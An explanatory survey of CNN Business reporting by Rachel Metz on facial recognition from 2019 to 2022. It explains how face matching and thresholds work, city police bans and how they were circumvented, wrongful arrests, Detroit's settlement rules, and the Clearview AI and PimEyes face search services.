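# Rachel Metz's CNN Business reporting on facial recognition, surveillance and algorithmic bias, 2019 to 2022

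## Metz's reporting and the technology it covered

Rachel Metz is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence for CNN Business from October 2018 until late 2022. In those years, US cities passed their first bans on facial recognition, the face search company Clearview AI became widely known, and state unemployment offices began asking claimants for face scans. Facial recognition software compares faces in images to identify people or confirm their identity. By 2019 it was used at airports, concerts and shops as well as by police departments, and no federal rules governed it.

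*CNN Business hires Metz to cover tech* (Roush, 2018), a notice on a business journalism trade site, gave Metz's start date as 22 October and her beat as artificial intelligence, virtual reality and augmented reality. She worked from San Francisco. She had been senior editor for mobile at MIT Technology Review, and before that she covered technology for the Associated Press from 2007 to 2012. *CNN tech reporter Metz among those laid off* (Roush, 2022) reported on 1 December 2022 that she had lost her job in a round of layoffs. In February 2023, Bloomberg News hired her to cover artificial intelligence, according to *Bloomberg hires Metz to cover artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2023).

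Metz wrote the stories on PimEyes and on unemployment benefits in the list that follows. The others circulate in copies or second-hand reports that show no byline, and the credit for them goes to CNN Business. Its main coverage of the subject in her years there ran as follows:

- May 2019: San Francisco votes to bar its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Campus Safety's *Facial-recognition Technology Banned in San Francisco* (2019) relays the CNN report.
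- 17 July 2019: CNN's *Beyond San Francisco, more cities are saying no to facial recognition* follows the bans to Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California.
- November 2019: CNN's *AI software defines people as male or female. That's a problem* covers software that labels faces by gender.
- 12 August 2020: CNN's *Think your mask makes you invisible to facial recognition?* (2020) covers companies adapting their software to pandemic masks.
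- May 2021: CNN's *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool* is Metz's account of PimEyes, a website that searches the internet for photos of a face.
- July 2021: Metz, in *Want your unemployment benefits?*, reports on states that send jobless claimants through a face check run by the company ID.me.
- November 2021: CNN's *Facebook Shutting Down Its Facial Recognition Software* covers the end of automatic face tagging on the social network.
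- Early 2022: the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, defends its own use of identity checks in a statement to CNN Business, which PYMNTS's *Facial Recognition Soon Required for IRS Website Users* quotes.
- May 2022: CNN's *Clearview AI agrees to restrict US sales of facial recognition* covers a legal settlement that keeps the company from selling its software to most US businesses.

### How the software compares faces

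A facial recognition system first finds the face in a photo and crops it to a standard size and angle. It then computes a faceprint, the set of numbers the software uses for comparison. News stories of the period usually described this step as measuring the face. Fortune (2020) described data points on the face and the distance between them, and the CNN stories on masks and on PimEyes explained it in much the same way.

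That picture fits older systems better than current ones. Since the mid-2010s, most developers have trained a neural network on very large sets of labelled photos to produce similar numbers for photos of the same person and different numbers for photos of different people. The output is typically a list of a few hundred numbers, none of which has to correspond to a physical measurement of the face. In its July 2019 story, CNN suggests that facial recognition may do worse on women and people of color because the training images were disproportionately male and white. That explanation makes sense only if the software learned from examples what to look for.

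A company that has a person's faceprint can delete the photo and still find the person. PimEyes told Metz that it saves no pictures from the web, only an index of facial measurements, which it can pair with each picture's web address. This is also why Facebook's 2021 promise to delete its face data mattered separately from its promise to stop tagging people. CNN reported that the data related to more than a billion people.

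To compare two faces, the software compares their faceprints and produces a similarity score. A common method treats each faceprint as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two faceprints, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. A score close to 1 means the arrows point in nearly the same direction. The vendor or the customer sets a match threshold, the score above which the software reports two faces as the same person.

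The result can be a false match, which reports two different people as the same person, or a false non-match, which reports two images of one person as different people. Suppose that two photos of a man, taken before and after he grew a beard, score 0.62, while a photo of him and a photo of his cousin score 0.65. A threshold of 0.60 accepts both pairs, so the cousin becomes a false match. A threshold of 0.70 rejects both, so the man's own photos become a false non-match. A threshold between the two scores produces both errors. Over millions of pairs, a higher threshold gives fewer false matches and more false non-matches, and a lower one does the opposite. A customer can reduce either error by changing the threshold, but reducing both requires better photos or software that produces better faceprints.

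During the pandemic, many people wore masks, which hide much of the face. A masked photo tends to score lower against an unmasked photo of the same person, so software using an unchanged threshold misses more true matches. CNN reported on a July 2020 test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory that evaluates vendors' algorithms, in which even the most accurate algorithms missed between 5% and 50% of correct matches. Vendors had submitted all of the algorithms before mid-March 2020, so the test covered software that had not been adapted to pandemic masks and did not show how well redesigned versions might perform.

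Two of the vendors, Tech5 and Trueface, told CNN they were working on software that would rely on the visible upper face. Marios Savvides, who studies biometric identification at Carnegie Mellon University, thought this made sense because the region around the eyes changes least as people age or gain weight. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, expected the risk of misidentification to rise "vastly" no matter how the companies tuned their algorithms, because the software would have less of the face to analyze.

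They were talking about different errors, and both could be right. A feature that stays the same over the years keeps two photos of one person similar, which reduces false non-matches. To prevent false matches, the feature also has to differ from person to person, and the eyes and forehead offer less room for such differences than a whole face does. The NIST figures in the story cover only false non-matches, so they neither support nor contradict Garvie's prediction.

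### Identification, verification and analysis

Face identification searches one face against a database of many. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) gives the standard police case, in which officers search a photo of a suspect fleeing a robbery against mugshots, the software returns a likely match, and officers go to question that person. Face verification compares one face with one claimed identity. A phone does this when it unlocks for its owner, and ID.me does it when it compares a claimant's video selfie with the photo on an ID card.

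Public language often did not distinguish identification from verification. CNN's July 2019 story described facial recognition as typically a comparison with a database, "such as mugshots", which would not make a reader think of unlocking a phone. The City of Portland, Oregon, used a wider definition in its own bans, passed in September 2020, which covered "identifying or verifying" a person. Metz distinguished the two explicitly in the unemployment story, where she contrasted ID.me's check with the kind of search a police department might run.

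Facial analysis guesses a trait such as gender or age from a face, without identifying the person. Its errors are wrong labels, not false matches. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, accused The New York Times and other outlets of confusing facial analysis with facial recognition. They had reported that Amazon's facial recognition was racially biased, based on an MIT Media Lab study that tested gender-labelling tools. ITIF was right that an error rate for gender labels is not an error rate for recognition, but finding out whether recognition has biases of its own takes a separate test.

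The distinction matters because the errors harm different people. In a police search, a false match can send officers to the wrong person's door, while a false non-match leaves a suspect unfound. In an identity check, a false non-match hurts the rightful person, and a false match helps an impostor. How much a false non-match hurts depends on the person's alternatives. Fortune reported that when masks defeated Face ID, Apple updated the iPhone so that users could get to the numeric passcode quickly. An unemployment claimant whose selfie fails may have to wait for a video call before receiving any money. With facial analysis, the harm comes from the label and how someone uses it, as when a system flags a transgender person to a security guard.

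Database size also separates identification from verification. An illustrative example, with invented round numbers, shows how much. Suppose the software makes one false match per million comparisons. A face check at a benefits office makes one comparison, so an impostor who tries a stranger's ID has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. A search of ten million faces makes ten million comparisons, and returns about ten wrong people:

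10,000,000 × (1 / 1,000,000) = 10

If the rate is ten times higher for one group, a search for a member of that group returns about a hundred wrong people. Researchers use the term "demographic differential" for a difference in error rates between groups, for example by race, sex or age. If the person the police want is in the database and the software finds them, the true match is one of about eleven results at the original rate and one of about 101 at the higher rate. If the person is not in the database, which the National Academies note can happen, every result is wrong. A stricter threshold would shorten both lists but miss more of the true matches.

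The same arithmetic explains a remark by Alexander Khanin, chief executive of the vendor VisionLabs, in Ars Technica's *How well can algorithms recognize your masked face?* He said that with fewer than 100,000 people in the database, "you will not feel the difference" when a face is partly hidden. At the illustrative rate, a search of 100,000 people returns a wrong person about once in ten searches. Clearview AI claimed in early 2020 to hold more than three billion photos; at the same rate, a single search would return some 3,000 wrong ones. A short list can also produce many false alarms if enough people walk past the camera. An arena that checks 50,000 ticket-holders against 3,000 faces makes 150 million comparisons and can expect about 150 false alarms in an evening.

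Real systems differ from this simple model. Error rates vary with the quality of the photo, false matches cluster among people who look alike, and some police systems return a fixed number of top-scoring faces however low the scores are, so a search always produces a candidate.

### How the stories were reported

Metz tries products herself where she can. For the PimEyes story, she paid for a subscription and searched for her own face, then for the faces of a friend and several colleagues, with their consent. For the unemployment story, she interviewed people who had struggled with ID.me or refused to use it, then put their complaints to the company's chief executive, Blake Hall.

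Metz also reported what companies would not tell her. The anonymous "PimEyes Team" answered some emailed questions, ignored others and declined to say where its staff worked. Metz compared the timestamps in the emails and found a nine-hour difference from California, which is consistent with Poland, where the company began, and with a number of other places. She presented this only as a potential clue. When Hall said that fraud fell as soon as states added the face check, she wrote that CNN Business could not independently confirm it. In the CNN story on gender labels, she reported that Amazon, Microsoft and IBM declined to comment, Kairos and Megvii did not respond, and Clarifai, a New York startup, was the only company willing to talk.

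Reporting of this sort is good evidence that something can happen, but weak evidence of how often it does. A journalist with headshots on several websites is unusually easy to find by a face search. Claimants who agree to describe a bad experience are not a random sample, and the success rates in the ID.me story come from Hall.

One background passage in the ID.me story deserves more caution than the interviews. Metz herself writes that facial recognition "has been shown to be less accurate when identifying people of color" and that several Black men have been wrongfully arrested because of its use. CNN's Facebook story repeats this almost word for word. Wrongful arrests come from police searches of a database. They are a reason to worry about facial recognition in general, as she says, but they are little evidence of how often a selfie check rejects the right person.

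### The disputes in the coverage

In these stories, city councillors and civil liberties groups wanted to stop police from using facial recognition at all, while police officials argued that it speeds up work they already do by hand with mugshots. People also disagreed about scraping, the automated copying of material such as photos from websites. Clearview AI built its database by scraping photos and limits its use to law enforcement. PimEyes, which says it does not scrape social media, lets anyone with an internet connection search for anyone's face.

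The remaining dispute is over biased error, which vendors tend to treat as an engineering problem that better software or more varied training photos can reduce. Some critics doubt it can be fixed, and others think fixing it would not be enough. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Texas at Austin, took the second view in the masks story. "Accurate technologies can also be very harmful," she told CNN. She worried that the pandemic had given companies a respectable reason to build software that recognizes covered faces, and thought people would have reacted differently if its stated purpose had been to identify people at protests.

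## Whether cities should ban police use of facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to bar its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, after its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 for the ban. Somerville, Massachusetts, followed in June and Oakland, California, in July, both by unanimous votes. In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses. Police officials and industry groups thought cities should regulate the technology rather than ban it. Since then, reporters and courts have found considerable evidence about how police use facial recognition, both where it is legal and where it is not.

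### What the bans forbid

The San Francisco ordinance applies to 53 departments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019) quotes the main clause, which forbids them to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or any information that comes from it. On paper, a department cannot avoid the ban by having someone else run the search. The ordinance exempts federally controlled facilities at the airport and the port. It does not cover businesses or residents, and CNN noted that police could still use footage from a person's Nest home camera in a criminal case. The ban was part of a broader surveillance law, which also requires departments to report every year on how they use their surveillance equipment.

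Somerville and Oakland forbid their departments to buy or use facial recognition for any purpose. Berkeley was considering a similar rule when CNN covered the spread of the bans in July 2019, and its council adopted one that October.

Portland passed two ordinances. The first took effect at once and bars city bureaus from using facial recognition, with narrow exceptions for verifying a person's own identity. It also stops bureaus from directing outside bodies to use the technology for them, as the Tenth Amendment Center (2020), an advocacy group, noted. The second took effect in January 2021 and covers private entities in places open to the public, such as hotels, restaurants and shops. Residents may still use facial recognition at home, according to *Portland Bans Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), a summary of CNN's report by the trade association NACS. Public schools are exempt, but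 the council dropped a draft exemption for airlines, and the ordinance affected at least one existing use, by a chain of food stores that scanned customers' faces before opening the door, according to news extracts in Silicon Florist's *Roundup* (2020). The law firm Perkins Coie warned clients in *Time to Face the Country's Strictest Facial Recognition Law* (2020) that people can sue violators for up to $1,000 per day of violation.

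Police in these cities had little to give up, so the bans were precautions. San Francisco's department had tested facial recognition between 2013 and 2017 but was not using it, Oakland's had no plans to buy it, and Portland's said it did not use it. Comparing crimes solved before and after a ban would therefore not show how losing the technology affects investigations.

### The case for a ban

Rebecca Kaplan, Oakland's council president and the sponsor of its ban, told CNN that being misidentified by police was "not just a minor inconvenience", because people have been shot and killed after such mistakes. Studies had found the software more likely to misidentify women and people of color, and Kaplan thought it could worsen the racial disparities in policing that Oakland had spent years trying to repair. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other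 City Departments*, described how a license plate reader's error had led to a stop at gunpoint in San Francisco.

Ben Ewen-Campen, who sponsored the ban in Somerville, objected that police around the country were adopting the technology with no guidelines and with "very little public understanding of actually how the technologies work". He thought cities had to act until the states and the federal government did. Cities could also act fast. Ewen-Campen proposed the ban in the spring and the council passed it on 27 June. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future added that councils control police budgets, which gives them a direct way to refuse the technology. The argument that cities must act because states haven't has weakened somewhat, since at least 15 states had rules on the technology by the spring of 2026, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit.

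Other supporters objected mainly to the invasion of privacy, rather than to inaccuracy. Aaron Peskin, who introduced the San Francisco ordinance, called the technology "so fundamentally invasive" that the city shouldn't use it. Jo Ann Hardesty, the Portland commissioner behind that city's bans, said people own their privacy and the council had to stop others from secretly gathering and selling it.

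The two lines of argument lead to different conclusions about a moratorium. Stop Crime SF, a residents' group, wanted San Francisco to suspend use of the technology until it improved, and the Oregon Bankers Association asked Portland for the same. A pause makes sense if the problem is false matches, but not if the problem is that the police can identify anyone in a crowd, because better software makes that easier. Brian Hofer, who runs the nonprofit Secure Justice and drafted several of the Bay Area bans, urged Portland not to settle for a pause. "Mission creep is a historical reality," he told the council, according to Ellis (2020) in *Portland passes nation's toughest restriction on facial recognition technology*.

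### The case against

Oakland's police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, told the city council that facial recognition speeds up the manual work of comparing crime scene images with mugshots. She considered a ban unnecessary because the city already limited purchases of surveillance technology. As a compromise, her department suggested banning only real-time use, in which software checks the faces in live video as people pass. Detectives could still run a photo through the software after a crime. The value of the time saved depends on how often such searches lead to the right person, and few departments keep the records needed to measure that.

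Cory Salzillo of the California State Sheriffs' Association warned that city bans could leave deputies working under different rules from one city to the next, because city police departments may contract with sheriffs for patrol or traffic services. He was right that police agencies overlap, and that overlap later gave officers in cities with bans a way to get searches done through other agencies.

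Industry groups objected to outright bans. Don Erickson, head of the Security Industry Association, said in a statement carried by Cities Today that a complete ban on private use was "not a rational answer" to the unrest in Portland in 2020. He was objecting to a ban covering shops and offices, so his argument has little bearing on police use. According to ITIF, a think tank, its own Daniel Castro called San Francisco's ordinance too extreme to be a model and said he would be surprised if many other cities adopted it. The Security Industry Association counted 21 cities or counties, plus the state of Vermont, that had voted to prohibit police use by May 2024. That is more than Castro seems to have expected, but a very small share of American local governments.

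### Whether officers catch false matches

Police departments usually respond to concerns about misidentification by saying that the software supplies only a lead, which an officer must then check. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI*, published in January 2025, compared this claim with police records. According to Biometric Update's summary, the Post's reporters identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23, at least 15 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Fortune (2025) noted that many departments do this even though they forbid it, and that in one case officers ignored DNA and fingerprints that pointed to another suspect.

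This happened at least once in 15 of the 23 departments, or about two-thirds, but that figure is not the share of arrests. The records also cover only searches that ended in an arrest, so the Post could not have counted a case in which a detective saw that the matched man was a foot too short and dropped the lead. The investigation is therefore strong evidence that officers often fail to check matches, but weaker evidence on how well checking works when they do it.

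The case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, bears on the second question. Sottile reported it for CNN in March 2026 in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. Police investigating a bank fraud in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran the photo on a fake ID through Clearview AI. The search produced a possible suspect who resembled Lipps, and West Fargo police shared the result with detectives in neighboring Fargo, who had similar cases. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) recounts that a Fargo detective then compared surveillance video with Lipps's social media and driver's license photos and concluded that she was the woman in the video.

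US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Kaplan had warned about a similar kind of encounter. Lipps spent more than five months in custody, until bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Fargo police say they cannot tell whether a probation matter or a fight over extradition lengthened her time in the Tennessee jail. In September 2026 she sued the city and the detective for $10 million.

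The software may not have been at fault. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo also submitted the surveillance photos. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) quotes him explaining that the photo on a fake ID does not have to show the person using it. Even a perfect search would have found the person in the ID photo, who may not have been the thief.

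The detective's own comparison could have caught this and didn't. One reason is that a face search picks out people who look like the photo, so the officer who checks the result is looking at a lookalike by design. Some invented numbers show how much that matters. Suppose a lead has an even chance of being right, and an officer accepts 95% of correct matches. If the officer would accept only 1% of random strangers, a "yes" from the officer raises the chance that the lead is right to 99%:

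0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

But if the software's lookalikes fool the officer half the time, the same "yes" raises it only to about 66%:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 0.66

A second look at the face adds little, much less than evidence unrelated to it, such as Lipps's bank records. Her lawyers say they have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had ever traveled to North Dakota.

Nobody knows how common wrongful arrests involving facial recognition are. Douglas MacMillan of The Washington Post counted seven known cases in May 2024, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counted at least 14 by the spring of 2026. Both counts leave out people who never learned that a face search had led the police to them. To find out how well human checking works, departments would have to log every search, including the ones officers dropped, and record what each officer decided and why. They could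 also give analysts unannounced test searches for people who are not in the database and measure how often the analysts pick someone anyway.

### Whether a local ban holds when a neighbor has the software

Police in at least two cities with bans asked other agencies to run their searches. MacMillan (2024) found that San Francisco officers had done so at least five times in 2020 and 2021. Most of the requests went to a fusion center, an office through which police agencies share intelligence, and one went to the police in Daly City. None returned a match. A police spokesman said the requests violated the ordinance and the department had not authorized them. The city imposed no consequences on the department.

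The workaround produced more results in Austin, Texas, which banned the technology in 2020. Police in the suburb of Leander had a Clearview AI account and gave Austin officers the results of at least 13 searches, six of which the officers had explicitly requested. "That's him! Thank you very much," one officer wrote back. Austin's rule, like San Francisco's, also forbids the use of information obtained from facial recognition, so better wording would not have prevented this.

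San Francisco's police made five known requests for facial recognition searches over several years, which is not many for a large department. Detroit, which had no ban, ran 115 searches in 2020 alone. The five requests came to light because San Francisco's ordinance makes the police report on their use of surveillance technology. This record doesn't quite support SFist's (2024) suggestion that the ban may have been a sham. Unreported searches are a harder problem. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, believes officers commonly sent out "be on the lookout" fliers in the hope that another agency would run the photo unasked. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But the head of the regional fusion center told MacMillan that his analysts always pass on a lead when they get a hit, whatever the receiving agency's policy.

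The New Orleans city council banned facial recognition in 2020, then loosened the rule in 2022 so that police could search for suspects in violent crimes. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with its own camera network, had been sending officers automatic alerts when its software spotted a wanted person in live video. This appeared to go well beyond what the 2022 rule allowed. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts that April. As Oakland's police chief, she had proposed banning only real-time use. That ban would have made a difference in New Orleans only if it also covered alerts from cameras run by others. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that a wrongful-arrest suit in Reno, Nevada, has also raised questions about police reliance on private security systems.

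Even in a city without a ban, officers can use another department's face search system without their leaders' approval. Zibolski said Fargo's police leadership had not known that West Fargo owned such a system and would not have allowed its use. He has since prohibited his officers from using other departments' systems.

The bans have had a mixed history. San Francisco's and Austin's were both in force in 2024, when MacMillan asked the two police departments about them. SFist reported that San Francisco voters had created an exception to their city's ban that March by approving a measure that lets police fly drones equipped with facial recognition. The Security Industry Association's tally of 21 cities and counties counts votes to prohibit, so it may include rules that have since changed, as the one in New Orleans did. Local governments are still considering the issue. In September 2026,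 a council committee in Maui, Hawaii, postponed a bill on facial recognition, which police there do not yet use, according to Maui Now's *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill* (2026).

The search logs of the agencies that own the software would show how often they run searches for police in cities with bans. An auditor could compare the logs with those cities' case files and count the searches that the cities never disclosed. Getting the logs is not easy. When BridgeDetroit asked the Michigan State Police how many searches they had run for Detroit, the agency wanted $1,000 to produce the records.

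### Whether strict rules can replace a ban

Detroit shows how rules can fail and how they might work. The city bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. The policy it adopted in 2019 limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required a supervisor to approve each match, and barred arrests based on a match alone. In February 2023, Detroit police nonetheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match.

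Lineups were one way around the 2019 rule. In Robert Williams's case, police put the photo the software had found into a set of six and showed the set to a store employee, who picked Williams. The employee had not been there during the theft and had only seen the surveillance video. The identification therefore relied on the same resemblance the software had found, though it looked like separate evidence. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls such a procedure "essentially" a rigged lineup.

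Williams sued, and the settlement of June 2024 is much more specific than the old policy. Detectives may not hold a lineup based on a face search alone, and a face search plus a lineup is never enough for an arrest warrant. They must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign off. They must also record how many other photos of the suspect were in the database but did not come up in the search. This requirement is clever because if the software matched one picture of a man and missed five others, the match may be due more to the lighting or the angle than to the face. Prosecutors receive these records whenever anyone is charged in the case, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The city admitted no liability under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024).

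Detroit's searches then fell to nine in 2025, which BridgeDetroit reported as a 91% drop from 2023, implying about 100 searches that year. The police department and the ACLU both credit the new policies, which took effect in August 2024, but the timing fits only in part because searches had already fallen by more than half. At the 2023 rate, police would have run nearly 60 searches by the end of July 2024, yet they ran only 28 in the whole year. Detectives may have been anticipating the settlement, or the lawsuits and bad publicity may have deterred them.

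Detroit no longer pays for its own facial recognition software and instead sends requests to the state police. The city's police department says its reports include those searches, so the change alone doesn't explain the drop either.

Fewer searches should mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest. It is harder to tell whether each remaining search is safer. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, whereas 60% of those in 2020 returned a possible match. Stricter analysts or harder cases could explain the difference. The ACLU of Georgia lists no wrongful arrest in Detroit after Woodruff's, but its list covers only publicly known cases, and Detroit had only three of those. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU attorney, calls the new rules the best in the country but still thinks the number of searches "should be zero".

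Elsewhere the usual rule, that a match is only a lead, has been weakly enforced, but that may be changing. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested for check fraud. Osorio alleges that the department's policy already treated facial recognition as a source of leads only. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also declined, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects officials from personal liability. Osorio still has to prove the case, but if such suits succeed, detectives will have a reason to follow rules that many now ignore.

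Detroit could supply much of the missing evidence. The settlement required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. The department says the audit is complete but had not given BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. It also says it has no data on how many searches led to an arrest or a conviction. Comparing those figures for the years before and after August 2024 could show whether the rules prevent bad arrests or only discourage searches. The court's power to enforce the rules ends in 2028.

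## Whether companies may build search engines for faces

City bans mostly govern who may run a face search and do not stop a company from collecting the faces. Clearview AI and PimEyes both collected photos of faces from the internet without asking the people in them, but made opposite choices about who could search.

### What the companies collect

Clearview's software crawls public web pages for faces. It copies each photo along with related data, computes a faceprint and stores the results in a searchable database, according to the British Upper Tribunal's ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Many photos came from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, and major tech companies told Clearview to stop because scraping broke their terms of service. The company now advertises more than 70 billion images, according to Biometric Update's profile *Clearview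 AI*, up from about three billion in early 2020.

PimEyes searches sites such as company pages, news outlets and pornography sites, and says it stays off social media. It keeps no copies of the pictures, so if someone has taken down an embarrassing photo, its search result would lead to a dead page, while Clearview might still have the photo.

Clearview sells to police and other government agencies, while anyone can use PimEyes, which told Metz that none of its business customers were law enforcement agencies. PimEyes instructs people on its site to search only for themselves but has no way to enforce this.

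### What Metz found on PimEyes

For her CNN story, Metz paid $29.99 for a month's subscription, which allowed 25 full searches a day. She uploaded old and new photos of herself, with different hairstyles, some with glasses and some without. Most of the correct results were familiar, such as work headshots and stills from videos in which she had tested gadgets, but a blurry picture from a friend's wedding in 2013 startled her. It showed part of her face in profile at the edge of the frame, with her eyes apparently closed, and she hadn't realized anyone was taking it.

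PimEyes also returned many pornographic images of women who looked like Metz. She knew they weren't her, but someone searching for a stranger might attribute the pornography to the wrong woman. When Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law searched for her own face, most of the wrong results showed similar-looking white women in their thirties. Such lookalikes can mislead ordinary users just as they mislead police officers. PimEyes claimed about 90% accuracy in 2021, and its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, now advertises 99.5%. Either figure could refer to the share of results that show the right person or to the share of a person's photos that the search finds.

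The site doesn't name the people in its results, but Metz was able to get from a selfie to her own name in a few clicks. That was an easy case, so she tried a friend with a smaller online presence. One of the first results came from his website, whose address includes his name. Her colleagues' selfies turned up photos of her boss's wedding and another manager's dog adoption, as well as a reporter's college photo that had become a meme. She could find several of these colleagues' names in a click or two.

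Rachel Thorn, a transgender professor at Kyoto Seika University, told Metz that searching with a recent photo of herself had brought up old ones in which she presented as masculine. Thorn also uploaded a selfie from an acquaintance who had worked in pornography, and found pornographic images of the acquaintance.

Metz had less success finding out who ran PimEyes, and the evidence she gathered didn't identify an owner. Registration records dated the domain to March 2017, and archived pages showed that the company began in Poland and still gave an address in Wrocław in August 2020. By 2021 its privacy policy named a company in the Seychelles, at an address that other businesses also appeared to use. That address showed where the company was registered, not where anyone worked, and the email timestamps indicated only a time zone. The company said new owners had bought the site in 2020, which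 Metz couldn't verify.

Two years later Allyn (2023), in *'Too dangerous'*, interviewed a named chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, an academic based in Georgia. Metz exchanged her emails in April, when Georgia is eleven hours ahead of California, so the nine-hour gap in the timestamps doesn't match Georgian time. Gobronidze may have joined after that exchange.

The archived pages showed how the company had changed its pitch. In October 2018 the site told users to upload a photo of whomever they wanted to find, and gave Angelina Jolie and Donald Trump as examples. In July 2020, soon after news stories about stalkers, it began urging visitors to protect their own privacy, though they could still search for other people.

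### The companies' defense

Clearview argues that it collects only what anyone can see online. Floyd Abrams, one of its lawyers, said its conduct was "fully protected by the First Amendment", according to CNN Business' *Clearview AI sued in California by immigrant rights groups, activists*. In this view, the company sorts public photos and gives police the results, much as a person might look through pictures and report what they found.

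Clearview AI also points to the cases its customers solve. In October 2026, its *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) announced that an operation with the National Child Protection Task Force had located 34 missing children and teens. This is the company's own publicity, and the total doesn't show how many of the children a face search helped to find. Still, investigators have an understandable reason to want scraped photos for this work, since a missing child is unlikely to be in a mugshot database.

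PimEyes says it helps people find revenge porn, fake profiles and other misuse of their pictures. It told Metz that harassers would break the law even if its search engine didn't exist, while victims can use it because it is open to everyone. Gobronidze told Allyn that critics overstate the abuse, because the site's detection tools had caught only a few hundred cases of misuse such as stalking or searching for children. But that count leaves out any cases the tools missed, and the software may have trouble distinguishing a man who uploads a photo of his ex-wife from someone helping a relative.

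A victim who wants to find her own pictures doesn't need to be able to search for anyone else. PimEyes told Metz that it could not verify who was searching. However, it could ask for a live selfie and compare it with the uploaded photo, as ID.me does with ID cards. This check would stop a good deal of casual snooping, although some people would find ways around it and honest users would have to hand over another image of their face. Köver (2026) reports in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that users still only had to tick a few boxes as of October 2026.

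PimEyes makes a better point when it says that harassers have other options. FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search* page invites visitors to upload "a face of a person of interest" and find that person's social media profiles. Shutting down one company would leave such rivals in business.

### Stalkers, police and consent

Lucie Audibert, a legal officer at the London human rights group Privacy International, told Metz that PimEyes becomes "a creepy stalking tool" when random citizens use it. She was perhaps even more worried about it than about Clearview, because of who might use it. Garvie thought that people could use a face search open to the public to identify someone for any reason, good or bad.

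The immigrants' rights groups Mijente and NorCal Resist sued Clearview in California in March 2021, along with four activists who had criticized the police and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). They asked the court to stop the use of Clearview in California and make the company delete its scans of Californians' faces. Their lawyer, Sejal Zota, called the technology "a terrifying leap toward a mass surveillance state". The plaintiffs mainly feared Clearview's government customers, so selling only to government agencies would not address that fear. ICE was one of those customers by May 2022, according to The Next Web's *Clearview AI clears the final hurdle* (2022).

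Both groups of critics also object that nobody asked the people in the photos for permission. Metz had never seen the wedding photo before, so she could hardly have chosen to publish it. The photo therefore doesn't fit the usual reply that people who post pictures publicly have given up their privacy.

### What the Illinois settlement changed

Illinois is unusual in requiring consent for faceprints. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, obliges a company to notify people and get their written permission before it collects a faceprint or other biometric identifier. The ACLU sued Clearview under this law in May 2020, together with groups representing domestic violence survivors, sex workers and immigrants, among others. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* sets out the terms of the May 2022 settlement:

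- Clearview may never again give private companies or individuals access to its face database anywhere in the United States, with narrow exceptions.
- For five years, it may not give access to any state or local agency in Illinois, including the police, or to any private entity there.
- It must stop offering free trials to individual police officers without their employers' knowledge.
- Illinois residents can upload a photo to have their faces blocked from search results, including results for police. Clearview must spend $50,000 on advertising this option.
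- For five years, it must keep trying to filter out photos taken in Illinois or uploaded from there.

Both sides declared victory. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU said Clearview could no longer treat people's biometric identifiers "as an unrestricted source of profit". Lee Wolosky, a lawyer for Clearview, said the company would make "no changes to its current business model", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU, declares 'a huge win'*. Both could be right, because Clearview had committed in 2021 to serving only law enforcement and wasn't selling to police in Illinois. The ACLU turned a policy Clearview could have dropped at any time into a court order. This mattered because the company had earlier offered its database to private companies and wealthy individuals.

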